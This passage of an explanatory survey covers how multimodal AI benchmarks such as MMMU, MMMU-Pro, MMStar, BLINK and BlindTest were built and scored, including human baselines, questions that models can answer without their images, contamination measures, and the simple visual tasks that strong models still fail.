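The project added human scores to its leaderboard on January 31, 2024, two months after the paper came out. The scores came from the 90 college seniors, who each answered the 30 validation questions in their subject. Yue and colleagues report overall scores of 76.2% for the "worst" experts, 82.6% for the "medium" ones and 88.6% for the "best".

Each subject had three students, so these figures probably combine the lowest, middle and highest scorers from each subject. On that reading, 88.6% is the combined score of 30 students, each chosen afterwards for having done best in their subject. No student answered all 900 questions. Some of the 30 were probably lucky, since each answered only 30 questions and one question is worth more than three percentage points.

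These figures are also well below the definition of expert AGI, which is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, so calling the students "experts" makes the comparison sound more demanding than it was. The best of three people picked at random from a group will, on average, be at the group's 75th percentile. The students were not a random sample, but even on the generous assumption that they were, 88.6% would correspond to about the 75th percentile of college seniors.

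### From 56.8% to the human range

Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V themselves, but most later scores come from the models' developers. All scores below are for the validation set.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4V | 56.8% |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 59.4% |
| By June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% |
| By June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2% |
| By June 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1% |
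| September 2024 | o1 | 78.2% |
| By April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 82.9% |

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported the first model score in the human range on MMMU. The model, o1, was trained to work through problems at length before answering, and OpenAI called it the first "to be competitive with human experts" on the test. Its score was two points above the bottom of the range and ten below the top.

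OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and claimed a new record on MMMU, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Introduces New o3 and o4-mini Reasoning Models* (2025). R&D World gives the score as 82.9%. On a set of 900 questions, that is equivalent to three more correct answers than the middle human figure and about 11 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a set of this size, either difference could be due to chance.

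It is less clear when models passed the top of the range. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) states that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, but it compares model scores of up to about 90% on MMMU-Pro with the human range from the original MMMU. Although the students never took MMMU-Pro, the conclusion is probably right, because MMMU-Pro was meant to be the harder test.

The test conditions also changed. Yue and colleagues used standard prompts and gave GPT-4V no solved examples, while OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for test-time computation. The 26-point rise therefore reflects better models, more computation per question and possibly some contamination. The scores don't show how much each contributed, but the improvement is too large and too consistent across developers to dismiss.

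### Exam competence, expert work and seeing

A model that scores over 80% on MMMU can answer short exam questions in many university subjects when part of the information is in a picture. Guessing can't explain such a score. Knowing only a few subjects can't explain it either, because no discipline makes up much more than a quarter of the test.

Expert work differs from answering exam questions, partly because an exam question supplies information that an expert would have to find. The MRI question is about the cause of "the finding in the left breast". A radiologist reading a screening scan has to determine whether there is a finding, and in which breast, and most scans have none. The radiologist must then decide what to do about any finding, without a list of options. The students who collected the questions were also told to avoid ones with very long answers, which ruled out most of what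 professionals write. When o1 outscored people with PhDs on GPQA, a text-only science test, OpenAI similarly cautioned that this did not mean the model was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

An MMMU score, like a MathVista score, is a poor measure of vision. The accounting question can't be answered without its image, but the image is a table of words and numbers that could be typed out without losing any information. The nine-point jump from GPT-4o to o1 is further evidence, since OpenAI presented o1 as an advance in reasoning rather than vision.

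OpenAI did claim an advance in perception with o3. According to its *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, both models can rotate and zoom into an image while they reason about it. But the companion post, *Thinking with images*, lists "basic perception mistakes" among their limitations and adds that misreading an image can lead to a wrong answer even when the reasoning is going well. A model could therefore match the middle group of students on university exams and still misread a simple picture.

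## 2024: MMStar, MMMU-Pro and the removal of questions that need no image

In 2024, two groups of researchers looked for benchmark questions that models could answer from the text alone, and built stricter tests from the rest. One group made MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions drawn from six benchmarks. The other, which included much of the original MMMU team, revised MMMU to make MMMU-Pro.

### Exam scores without the pictures

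Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave 22 language models the text of six benchmarks without the images. In the runs where each model was first given two solved examples, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had the highest average score. The table compares it with GPT-4V, which had the images.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Qwen1.5-72B without images | GPT-4V with images |
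|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 42.4% | 53.6% |
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| AI2D | 23.8% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| SEED-Bench | 24.3% | 40.7% | 71.6% |
| MathVista | 17.9% | 26.3% | 44.7% |
| MMBench | 0.0% | 21.1% | 69.6% |

On MMMU, the language model got 79% of GPT-4V's score without seeing anything, or 64% after the correction for guessing. The images mattered much more on SEED-Bench and MMBench, which focus on natural images. (The chance level for ScienceQA looks too low, since guessing there succeeds about 40% of the time. MMBench's is zero because it uses what *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) calls circular evaluation: the model answers each question several times with the options in different positions, and gets credit only if it is right every time.)

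Some of the questions contain their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", ask for a fact that the model learned in training, so the image is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues suggest asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image. They gave the questions, without the images, to eight of the larger language models. For 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, 46.2% of AI2D questions and about 20% of MMMU questions, at least six of the eight models answered correctly.

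These baselines depend heavily on whether a model guesses or refuses to answer. Without the two solved examples, Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU, roughly the chance level. The examples doubled its score, mainly by making it refuse less often and showing it the expected format. They surely taught it very little about the subjects tested, such as art history and accounting.

MMMU's problem also differs from that of the 2015 VQA dataset, where models learned from thousands of training questions that "tennis" was a good answer. Brown and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of four fifths of MMMU's multiple-choice validation questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been tested. The training changed its score from 34.2% to 33.6%. The same procedure added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, the video test in which "2" is often the right count.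 Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of those MMMU questions correctly without the images. Its success must come mostly from what it learned before it took the test. Rebalancing the answers, as Goyal and colleagues did for VQA v2, would therefore not help much, which leaves rewriting or removing the questions.

### Multi-modal gain and leakage

Chen and colleagues also looked for contamination. Most vision-language models are made by training an existing language model further on images and text. If a vision-language model scores higher than its original language model when both receive only the text of the questions, it must have learned something in the additional training that helps with the text alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the additional training data included the test questions.

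They define two measures. If S_v is the vision-language model's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the underlying language model, then

multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t).

The gain is the "visual gain" described earlier. GPT-4V's three scores on MMMU are 53.6%, 45.1% and 41.2%, assuming, as Chen and colleagues do, that its underlying language model is GPT-4 Turbo. Its gain is 53.6 − 45.1 = 8.5 points and its leakage is 45.1 − 41.2 = 3.9 points.

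The most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model that scored 44.8% on MMMU with the images and 43.6% without them. Its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%, so the leakage is 17.9 points. But that comparison uses Mixtral's score without solved examples. With two examples, Mixtral scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. The same substitution changes several of the other large leakage figures:

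| Model and test | Vision-language model without images | Language model, no examples | Language model, two examples | Published leakage | Leakage using two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE, MMMU | 43.6% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| Monkey-Chat, MMMU | 32.4% | 19.8% | 30.6% | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL, MMMU | 32.2% | 21.6% | 28.7% | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| TinyLLaVA, MMMU | 30.0% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 10.0 | 10.1 |
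| GPT-4V, SEED-Bench | 28.4% | 10.1% | 26.8% | 18.3 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 10.1% on SEED-Bench, less than half the chance level, and a model is unlikely to score that low unless it often declines to answer. Much of the published leakage therefore seems to reflect models becoming more willing to guess. The comparison in the last column isn't perfectly fair either, since only the language model gets examples there. Even real leakage may not be contamination, because a model trained on many science questions may learn some science from them.

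The measure also misses contamination from the earlier stage. If the language model has already memorized a test question, both models will tend to answer it correctly, and the difference will be zero. In one example from Chen and colleagues, 16 of the 22 language models correctly answered a question that seems to require its image. They attribute this to recall from training data, which is plausible, but a shared preference for the most natural-sounding option would produce the same result.

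### How MMStar's 1,500 questions were chosen

To build MMStar, Chen and colleagues started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks. They had eight language models try to answer each question without the image, and kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly.

The filter is strict enough to discard many good questions, but the pool was large enough for the researchers to accept the loss. If a four-option question requires its image and the eight models guess independently, the probability that three or more guess right is about 32%. The 48% of questions that the filter removed is therefore not an estimate of how many can be answered without the image.

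The MMStar researchers then had 16 vision-language models answer the remaining questions with the images, and sorted the questions into four difficulty levels by how many models answered them correctly. Three experts reviewed questions by hand to check that the answer depended on the image, and chose 1,500 that covered a range of difficulties. The set has 250 questions for each of six abilities: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about individual objects, logical reasoning, science and technology, and mathematics.

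Language models without images scored no better than about chance on the finished MMStar test. This was nearly guaranteed for the eight models used to filter the questions, so the other models are a fairer check. The best of those scored 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random choice. Brown and colleagues later tried their training procedure on MMStar, and it raised their small model's score by only 5.4 points.

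GPT-4V had the highest score with images, 57.1% at high resolution and 46.1% at low resolution. The 11-point gain from sharper images is good evidence that MMStar measures seeing to some extent. The average multi-modal gain across the 16 models was 20.0 points on MMStar and 5.8 on MMMU. Chen and colleagues suggest that MMMU's gain was low because its subjects had little overlap with the models' training data, but its questions that needed no image must have contributed too.

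### Building MMMU-Pro

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began with a similar filter. They gave MMMU's questions without images to four open language models (Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B). They required an answer even when a model's output indicated that the image was necessary, which avoids the problem of refusals. They ran each model ten times on each question and counted the question as answerable by that model if it was right more than five times. They removed any question that at least three of the four models could answer.

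This rule rarely removes a good question by luck. Even if each model made one blind guess and repeated it all ten times, at least three of the four would be right on only about 5% of four-option questions. But the rule is lenient, because a question stays in the pool even if two of the models answer it correctly every time.

The researchers drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 for each of MMMU's 30 subjects. They increased the number of options from the usual four to as many as ten, because the options can reveal the answer. One MMMU question requires matching the five stages of a bacteriophage infection, in which a virus attacks a bacterium, to the letters A to E in a figure. The correct option is attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis. The other three options put the same stages in a different order, such as penetration before attachment. Llama3-70B replied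 that it could not see the image, but that the standard sequence made the first option likely.

Answering the question required only some knowledge of biology and the assumption that the letters in the figure follow the course of the infection. The visual part of the task, identifying what the figure shows at each letter, was unnecessary. Shuffling the letters in the figure would fix this question, but adding more options would not, since the natural order would stand out as clearly among nine wrong orders as among three.

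GPT-4o wrote the additional options, Claude 3.5 screened out irrelevant or illogical ones, and people reviewed the results in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

Finally, annotators made a second version of each question by displaying the text and image together on a simulated screen and taking a photograph or screenshot. They varied the backgrounds, fonts and text sizes. In this "vision-only" version, as in the MathVerse version of the same name, the model has to read the question from the picture.

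The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the vision-only score. Yue, Zheng and colleagues also report results with the original four options, but only for comparison. Other researchers don't always use the official score. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how much prompts affect scores, tested most of its models only on the four-option version, which is considerably easier.

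### From 69.1% to 49.7%

Every model did much worse on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMMU validation | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Vision-only | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% | 46.9% |
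| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% | 25.0% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Yue, Zheng and colleagues take the size of the drop as a sign that the new test "successfully mitigates the shortcuts and guessing strategies" available in MMMU. But the individual steps don't support reading GPT-4o's whole loss of 19.4 points, from 69.1% to 49.7%, as the part of its MMMU score that came from shortcuts.

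GPT-4o scores 4.4 points lower in the second column than in the first, but the two columns cover different questions. Only 577 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions come from the validation set on which GPT-4o scored 69.1%. In addition, questions that a language model can answer without the picture are often easy for a model that uses it. Suppose such questions make up a fifth of MMMU and GPT-4o gets 90% of them right. Its accuracy on the rest is then (69.1 − 0.2 × 90)/0.8, or about 64%, which is close to its score in the second column. The calculation gives the same result whether or not GPT-4o used the pictures in the easy questions.

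The next step keeps the same questions but raises the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o's score falls by 10.7 points. Some of this drop is expected because guesses are less likely to be right. Under the guessing model described earlier, a score of 64.7% with a chance level of 24.9% means that GPT-4o knew about 53% of the answers and guessed the rest. With a chance level of 12.8%, the same knowledge would produce a score of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or about 59%. Fewer correct guesses thus account for 5.7 points of the drop, and the other 5.0 need another explanation.

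GPT-4o may have been eliminating implausible options, which is a shortcut, or the new options may have made the questions harder in a legitimate way. Yue, Zheng and colleagues found that models often choose the option closest to their result, so a slightly wrong calculation can still lead to the right answer when the options are far apart, but to a wrong one when they are close together. They also saw models confuse similar concepts. A student who half understood the subject would lose marks for the same reasons.

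GPT-4o scores another 4.3 points lower on the vision-only version. This version doesn't remove shortcuts in the wording, because a model that can read the screenshot gets the same question, options and clues as before. The screenshot adds a reading task, which weaker models found far more difficult. VILA-1.5-40B fell almost to chance and dropped from 12th to 21st among the 22 models. By contrast, no model moved more than two places between MMMU and the ten-option version.

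A new human test could have helped to separate shortcuts from added difficulty, because people would also lose points if the options were harder to tell apart. But the paper's human scores are estimates based on the old MMMU results, so they can't separate the two.

### Writing out steps and reading the screen

Yue, Zheng and colleagues tested each model with a prompt to answer directly and with a prompt to think step by step, and reported the better result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option version when it answered directly and 55.0% when it wrote out its steps. The pictures were the same both times, so the 12-point difference probably reflects reasoning more than perception.

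Results by discipline support this. On the vision-only version, prompting GPT-4o to write out its steps raised its score from 23.2% to 37.7% in technology and engineering and from 42.8% to 57.5% in business, but only from 61.6% to 63.1% in art and design. The same prompting lowered some other models' scores, including LLaVA-OneVision-72B's in art and design, which fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. The researchers suggest that models that lose accuracy may have trouble following instructions or keeping to the required answer format.

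MMMU-Pro also examined whether poor reading explained the low vision-only scores, by having models copy out the text in each picture and comparing the copy with the original. The comparison used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. Reading accuracy is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer text. A model that reads "lysis" as "lyses" has made one change in five characters, for an accuracy of 80%.

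GPT-4o's reading accuracy was 92.3%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B read almost equally well, at 87.8% and 88.1%, but scored 24.0% and 38.0% on the questions, so copying the text accurately was clearly not enough. Telling models to write out the question before solving it also made little difference. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.4% to 49.7%, and no model gained more than about three points. Reading alone could explain the failure of some of the weakest models, such as LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had a reading accuracy of only 36.6%.

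GPT-4o can copy the text of a vision-only question accurately and still answer it wrongly. One question uses a political cartoon that depicts the United States at several dates from 1783 to 1899, gaining territory each time. When GPT-4o received the question as text, it went through the dates in turn and correctly concluded that the cartoon presents expansion as natural and welcome abroad. In the vision-only version, it copied the question and all the options accurately, but described the cartoon as critical of expansion and chose a wrong answer. Yue, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's vision-only responses were generally shorter, with more description and less analysis. They suggest that the heavier visual task leaves less capacity for reasoning, but they did not test this.

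### What the filters missed

A filter of this kind removes only the questions that particular models can answer without the image, and leaves in others that can also be answered without it. One of MMMU-Pro's examples shows this. A solid copper bar 1.25 meters long carries a torque, or twisting load, of 250 newton-meters. The text gives the copper's shear modulus (45 gigapascals), the maximum shear stress (30 megapascals) and the maximum angle of twist (2.5 degrees, or 0.0436 radians). The task is to find the smallest diameter, d, that satisfies both limits.

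For a solid round bar, the stress limit requires

d³ = 16 × 250 / (π × 30 × 10⁶), so d ≈ 34.9 millimeters,

and the twist limit requires

d⁴ = 32 × 250 × 1.25 / (π × 45 × 10⁹ × 0.0436), so d ≈ 35.7 millimeters.

The larger value satisfies both, and 35.7 millimeters is the correct option. Every number in the calculation comes from the text. The question passed the filter because the language models of 2024 could not reliably do the engineering, so a later model that can will answer correctly without the image.

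Yue, Zheng and colleagues use this question to show how a model can get an answer right by luck when there are few options. With the original three options, GPT-4o chose the correct answer, 35.7, after faulty working. With nine, it calculated 55.68 and chose 55.7, which is wrong. But 55.7 was also one of the original three options, so the model could have made the same mistake with those. The example shows that a model can choose the right answer after faulty working, but it does not show that the extra options exposed the fault.

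The researchers acknowledge that subtle statistical shortcuts may remain in MMMU-Pro. A filter also becomes less effective as models learn more. The five recent models that Yuan and colleagues tested without images averaged 51.2% on the original MMMU. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested a newer model on MMMU-Pro with the images removed. Yuan and colleagues then filtered all 18 benchmarks in their study, removing questions that models could answer without the image, questions that nearly all models got right with it, and faulty questions. This left only 15.7% of MMMU. They warn that their selection also depends on the models they used and will need to be repeated.

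They also found that filtering lowered the average score across 27 models by 20.3 points but hardly changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Unfiltered questions may therefore be good enough for judging which of two models is generally stronger, but they are much less suitable for estimating how well either one uses images.

Filtering can raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because language models usually fail to give those answers and so the questions tend to survive. If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong and filtering removes a fifth of the questions, all of them sound, the share rises to 6.25%. For *DatBench*, DatologyAI had GPT-5.2 review questions that 27 small models had all got wrong. It discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as mislabeled, ambiguous or unreadable, so the share with wrong reference answers alone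 is probably lower. The company chose a strict standard and accepts that GPT-5.2 may have misread some specialized questions.

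## 2024 to 2026: simple visual tasks that strong models fail

MMStar and MMMU-Pro kept questions that seemed to need their images, but answering them still takes knowledge, reading and often calculation. Other researchers wrote tests without those demands, asking, for example, which way a dog is facing. Models that did well on university exam questions did badly on many of these tests. Scores have risen since, but in late 2026 the best model scored only about 55% on a new test of everyday visual judgment, while people scored 93%. Leading models were then scoring about 90% on MMMU-Pro.

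### MMVP: pairs that CLIP treats as alike

Most open vision-language models in early 2024 used CLIP, an image encoder trained to match images with their captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for details that CLIP does not capture well. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the paper compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. The images in such a pair probably differ in some visible way that CLIP barely encodes.

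They then inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The result, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 image pairs and 300 questions.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. A model that cannot tell the two dogs apart gets no credit if it gives the same answer for both. Random guessing gets both answers right a quarter of the time. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues used the same scoring rule for their clip-art scenes.

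People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored above the 25% chance level, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. The human figure seems to count single questions instead of pairs, but people would have got about 91% of the pairs right even if every mistake fell in a different pair.

MMVP's questions come from cases where CLIP had already failed, so the test can't show how common such failures are. To see whether the models failed on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, the researchers sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. They also had CLIP and its successors match pairs of images to short descriptions. The original CLIP got 19.3% of these pairs right. The best of its larger successors got 39.3%, and one with five billion parameters got 33.3%. Two vision-language models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5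 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Nine types are few points for a correlation, but a further experiment supports the link to CLIP. LLaVA's MMVP score improved when the researchers added DINOv2's output to its input. Replacing too much of CLIP's output made the model worse at following instructions, but they avoided this by interleaving the two encoders' patches.

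### BLINK: depth, correspondence and other quick judgments

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 tasks, most of them classic problems in computer vision, into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. People can answer most of the questions within seconds. The depth task is to say which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. The correspondence task is to match a marked point in one photograph to one of four marked points in another view of the same scene.

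People averaged 95.70% and GPT-4V 51.26%, with a chance level of 38.09%. The correction for guessing turns these into roughly 93% and 21%. Fu and colleagues also tried specialist programs, each built for one kind of visual task. This table shows results on the validation half of the questions:

| Task | Chance | GPT-4V | Specialist | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which point is closer | 50% | 59.68% | 97.58% | 99.59% |
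| Same spot in another view | 25% | 33.72% | 96.51% | 99.56% |
| Which way the camera moved | 50% | 55.64% | 90.22% | 92.10% |
| Which surface is darker | 33.33% | 38.81% | 77.61% | 99.63% |
| Which image is a real photograph | 25% | 34.09% | 68.94% | 100% |

The specialists show that software could get the depth and correspondence answers from the pixels, so the images did contain enough information.

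In 20% of a sample of 140 errors, GPT-4V described a marked point as being somewhere else in the image. A model might therefore judge depth correctly, but at the wrong point. Red markers also worked better than gray ones.

Fu and colleagues chose BLINK's tasks because the answers are hard to put into words. To test this, they had GPT-4V write a detailed caption for each image and gave the caption to text-only GPT-4. On MMBench, this method scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the images. On MMMU, it scored 47.2%, which was 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V. On BLINK, it did no better than chance. Much of what MMBench tests can therefore be conveyed in a paragraph of text. The BLINK result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4V wrote the captions, and a model that can't judge which of two points is closer won't include the answer in its description.

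### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, did without photographs altogether. Their test, BlindTest, consists of lines, shapes and letters on a plain background. One task shows two lines, each with a single bend, and asks how many times they cross. The answer is always zero, one or two. These are the results for two of the four main models they tested:

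| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | 33.33% | 41.61% | 75.36% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 75.91% | 90.82% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77% | 74.23% | 87.88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 41.25% | 66.46% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 20.21% | 77.71% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 55.83% | 92.08% |
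| Count a grid's rows and columns | 4.55% | 39.58% | 74.26% |
| Count colored paths between two stations | 33.33% | 53.19% | 58.19% |

The four models averaged 58.07%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.84%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assume that humans would score 100%. That is a little high for the hardest pictures of two circles, where the gap is less than three pixels. But GPT-4o also made mistakes when the gap was as wide as the circles' radius.

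A poor score could mean that a model misunderstood the question or couldn't count. The researchers tested this by moving the shapes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles then rose from 66% to 100%, so it understood the question and could count circles that weren't crowded together. GPT-4o also did very well on ordinary eye charts, which show separate symbols.

Progress on BlindTest was uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 points more than Claude 3 Sonnet, the model it replaced. It answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly, so "blind" is a strong word for it. A later version of the paper added Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75%. A variant that reasons at length before answering scored 71.59%, so the extra reasoning didn't help. In one example, the model tried to trace the lines on a map in writing but missed some of those leading to one station.

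### Is the detail lost or unused?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* places the fault in the encoder. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues initially suspected the encoder too, because in the usual design it processes the picture before the model takes the question into account. It therefore can't focus on the gap between two circles when the question is about that gap.

They tested the encoders of two small open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to answer one question from the encoder's output. If the probe succeeds, the encoder must have kept the relevant information. The probes reached at least 99.47% accuracy on whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross, using output from either before or after the projector. The information had therefore reached the language model, which still failed to answer correctly. A comparison of two versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision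 supports this. They have identical encoders, but the one with the larger language model was much better at naming the circled letter.

These findings and MMVP's are partly about different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The CLIP comparison used one list of numbers for each whole image, while a vision-language model usually receives a separate list for each patch. The patches may preserve details that the overall list loses. A probe's task is also easier than a language model's, because the probe trains on many pictures of the same kind and answers only one question. Its success shows that the information is recoverable, but not that a language model can readily use it. Encoders may well lose some details, such as a dog's orientation, and pass on others that the language model fails to use.

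SpaceCast-Bench, a 2026 test from Zhejiang University, separates seeing from reasoning. A model sees photographs of a room and must work out what would change if, for example, someone moved the bed 1.5 meters north. According to Leiphone's *How big is the gap in VLMs' predictive spatial reasoning?* (2026), the best of 21 models scored 58.0% and people scored 87.2%. When the researchers also supplied the objects' positions, sizes and orientations as text, the proprietary models' accuracy rose by an average of 30.7 points. The experiment doesn't show whether, without the text, the encoder lost the layout or the language model failed to use it.

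### Five-legged dogs

A model's answer may also reflect a familiar pattern rather than the image itself. When a BlindTest image had more than five overlapping circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the Olympic logo, which has five rings, influenced these answers.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering images of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg and chickens a third, added a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, and removed single pieces from chessboards set up for the start of a game. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models scored 100% on the unaltered images, but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg.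 On the altered images, 75.70% of their answers matched the usual number.

The 17.05% score overstates the models' ability, because one of the seven categories consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, and guessing gets half of those right. The average of the other six is 11.4%. The perfect score on the unaltered images is also weak evidence that the models can count, since a model that recognizes a dog and answers "4" without checking the legs will be right about nearly every dog. That answer comes from a language prior, like "tennis" in VQA, but one learned from general training data.

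Vo and colleagues found that a probe trained on encoder output could count the legs with 95.26% accuracy, which suggests that the encoder is not the source of the errors. They then removed the backgrounds from all the altered images, which took away some of the cues to what the subject was. The models' accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the usual number fell to 35.12%. Adding a name such as "Adidas" to the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

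But expectation explains only some of the errors. When the backgrounds were removed, the share of all answers that were wrong but weren't the usual number rose from about 7% to about 27%. Once the models stopped relying on the familiar answer, they often miscounted. Models trained specifically to count did better, but scored only 36.02%.

People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of these changes are easy to miss in a hurry. But a person who misses a fifth leg can usually find it when asked to look again, whereas telling the models to double-check their answers made little difference. In two open model families, larger models relied on the usual answer more than smaller ones did. Vo and colleagues found similar behavior in GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025.

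### ZeroBench: questions chosen because models fail them

*ZeroBench* was designed to stay difficult for longer than other tests. Its creators tested difficult visual questions on the leading models of early 2025 and kept only those that the models failed. ZeroBench's own site therefore lists these models at 0% with one attempt per question. With five attempts, models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1% or 2% of the questions correctly at least once.

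The initial score of zero is weak evidence of how well models see, because the way the questions were selected guaranteed it. Later scores are more informative. Over the following year, the best results rose to 19% for questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts, and 6% for questions answered correctly all five times. Models were improving on questions chosen because earlier models failed them, but they seldom answered the same question correctly every time.

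### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more recent test, with 522 questions about ordinary scenes in 288 images and 234 video clips. The questions were not filtered by whether models failed them. One asks whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, and another asks why someone in a clip stops running after a bus. A third requires the model to work out the hidden label on a beaker from the sequence of labels on the beakers next to it.

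The researchers rejected questions that a sharper close-up would settle at once, and those that required calculation or special training. The test therefore depends less than BlindTest on noticing detail and more on inferring what a scene implies. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 grades the answers against criteria written by people. An answer must meet every criterion to count as correct.

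OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the paper, 53.6%. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so guessing from the question explains very little of its result. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was listed slightly higher, at 55.4%, on Scale Labs, the site of the company that developed the test with the startup Elorian. Both scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference may be due to chance.

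The human score is high partly because reviewers removed questions whose answers people disagreed on. Only 522 of the 3,466 original questions passed all the checks. But the gap of almost 40 points is still too large to dismiss for this reason, since people agree on the answers to the remaining questions.

Scores have been rising quickly. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 31.2%, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. More reasoning helped overall, but not in every case. On questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 14 points lower at the reasoning setting just above "high" than at "high".

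Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failure to infer something that the scene doesn't show, and 5% to faulty logic. They counted judging whether one thing would fit inside another as perception, though many people would call it reasoning. The most common specific causes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, person or role.

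### What image tools change

All the BlindTest results above come from models that received a picture once and answered. Many newer models can also run code that crops, enlarges or measures the picture, and then look at the result. Enlarging helps because the encoder processes the picture in patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a spot 10 pixels across may fall within a single patch. After a fourfold enlargement, the spot is 40 pixels across and covers several patches, so more of the encoder's output can represent it.

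When a model can use tools, its score also depends on whether it examines the image more closely, selects the right region and writes working code. Some tests are designed to measure this. The problems in Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, for example, require models to crop, edit or enhance images to find the details they need.

*VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 161 questions about scientific images, which models answer with access to tools. The company ran every model three times on each question and counted a question as solved only if all three answers were right. On November 6, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions solved (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101.

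This rule is strict, because a model with an 86% chance of answering a question correctly would get all three runs right only about 64% of the time. It also separates models that look alike by other measures. GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi scored 45%. Artificial Analysis argues that scientists can't rely on a result that changes from one run to the next.

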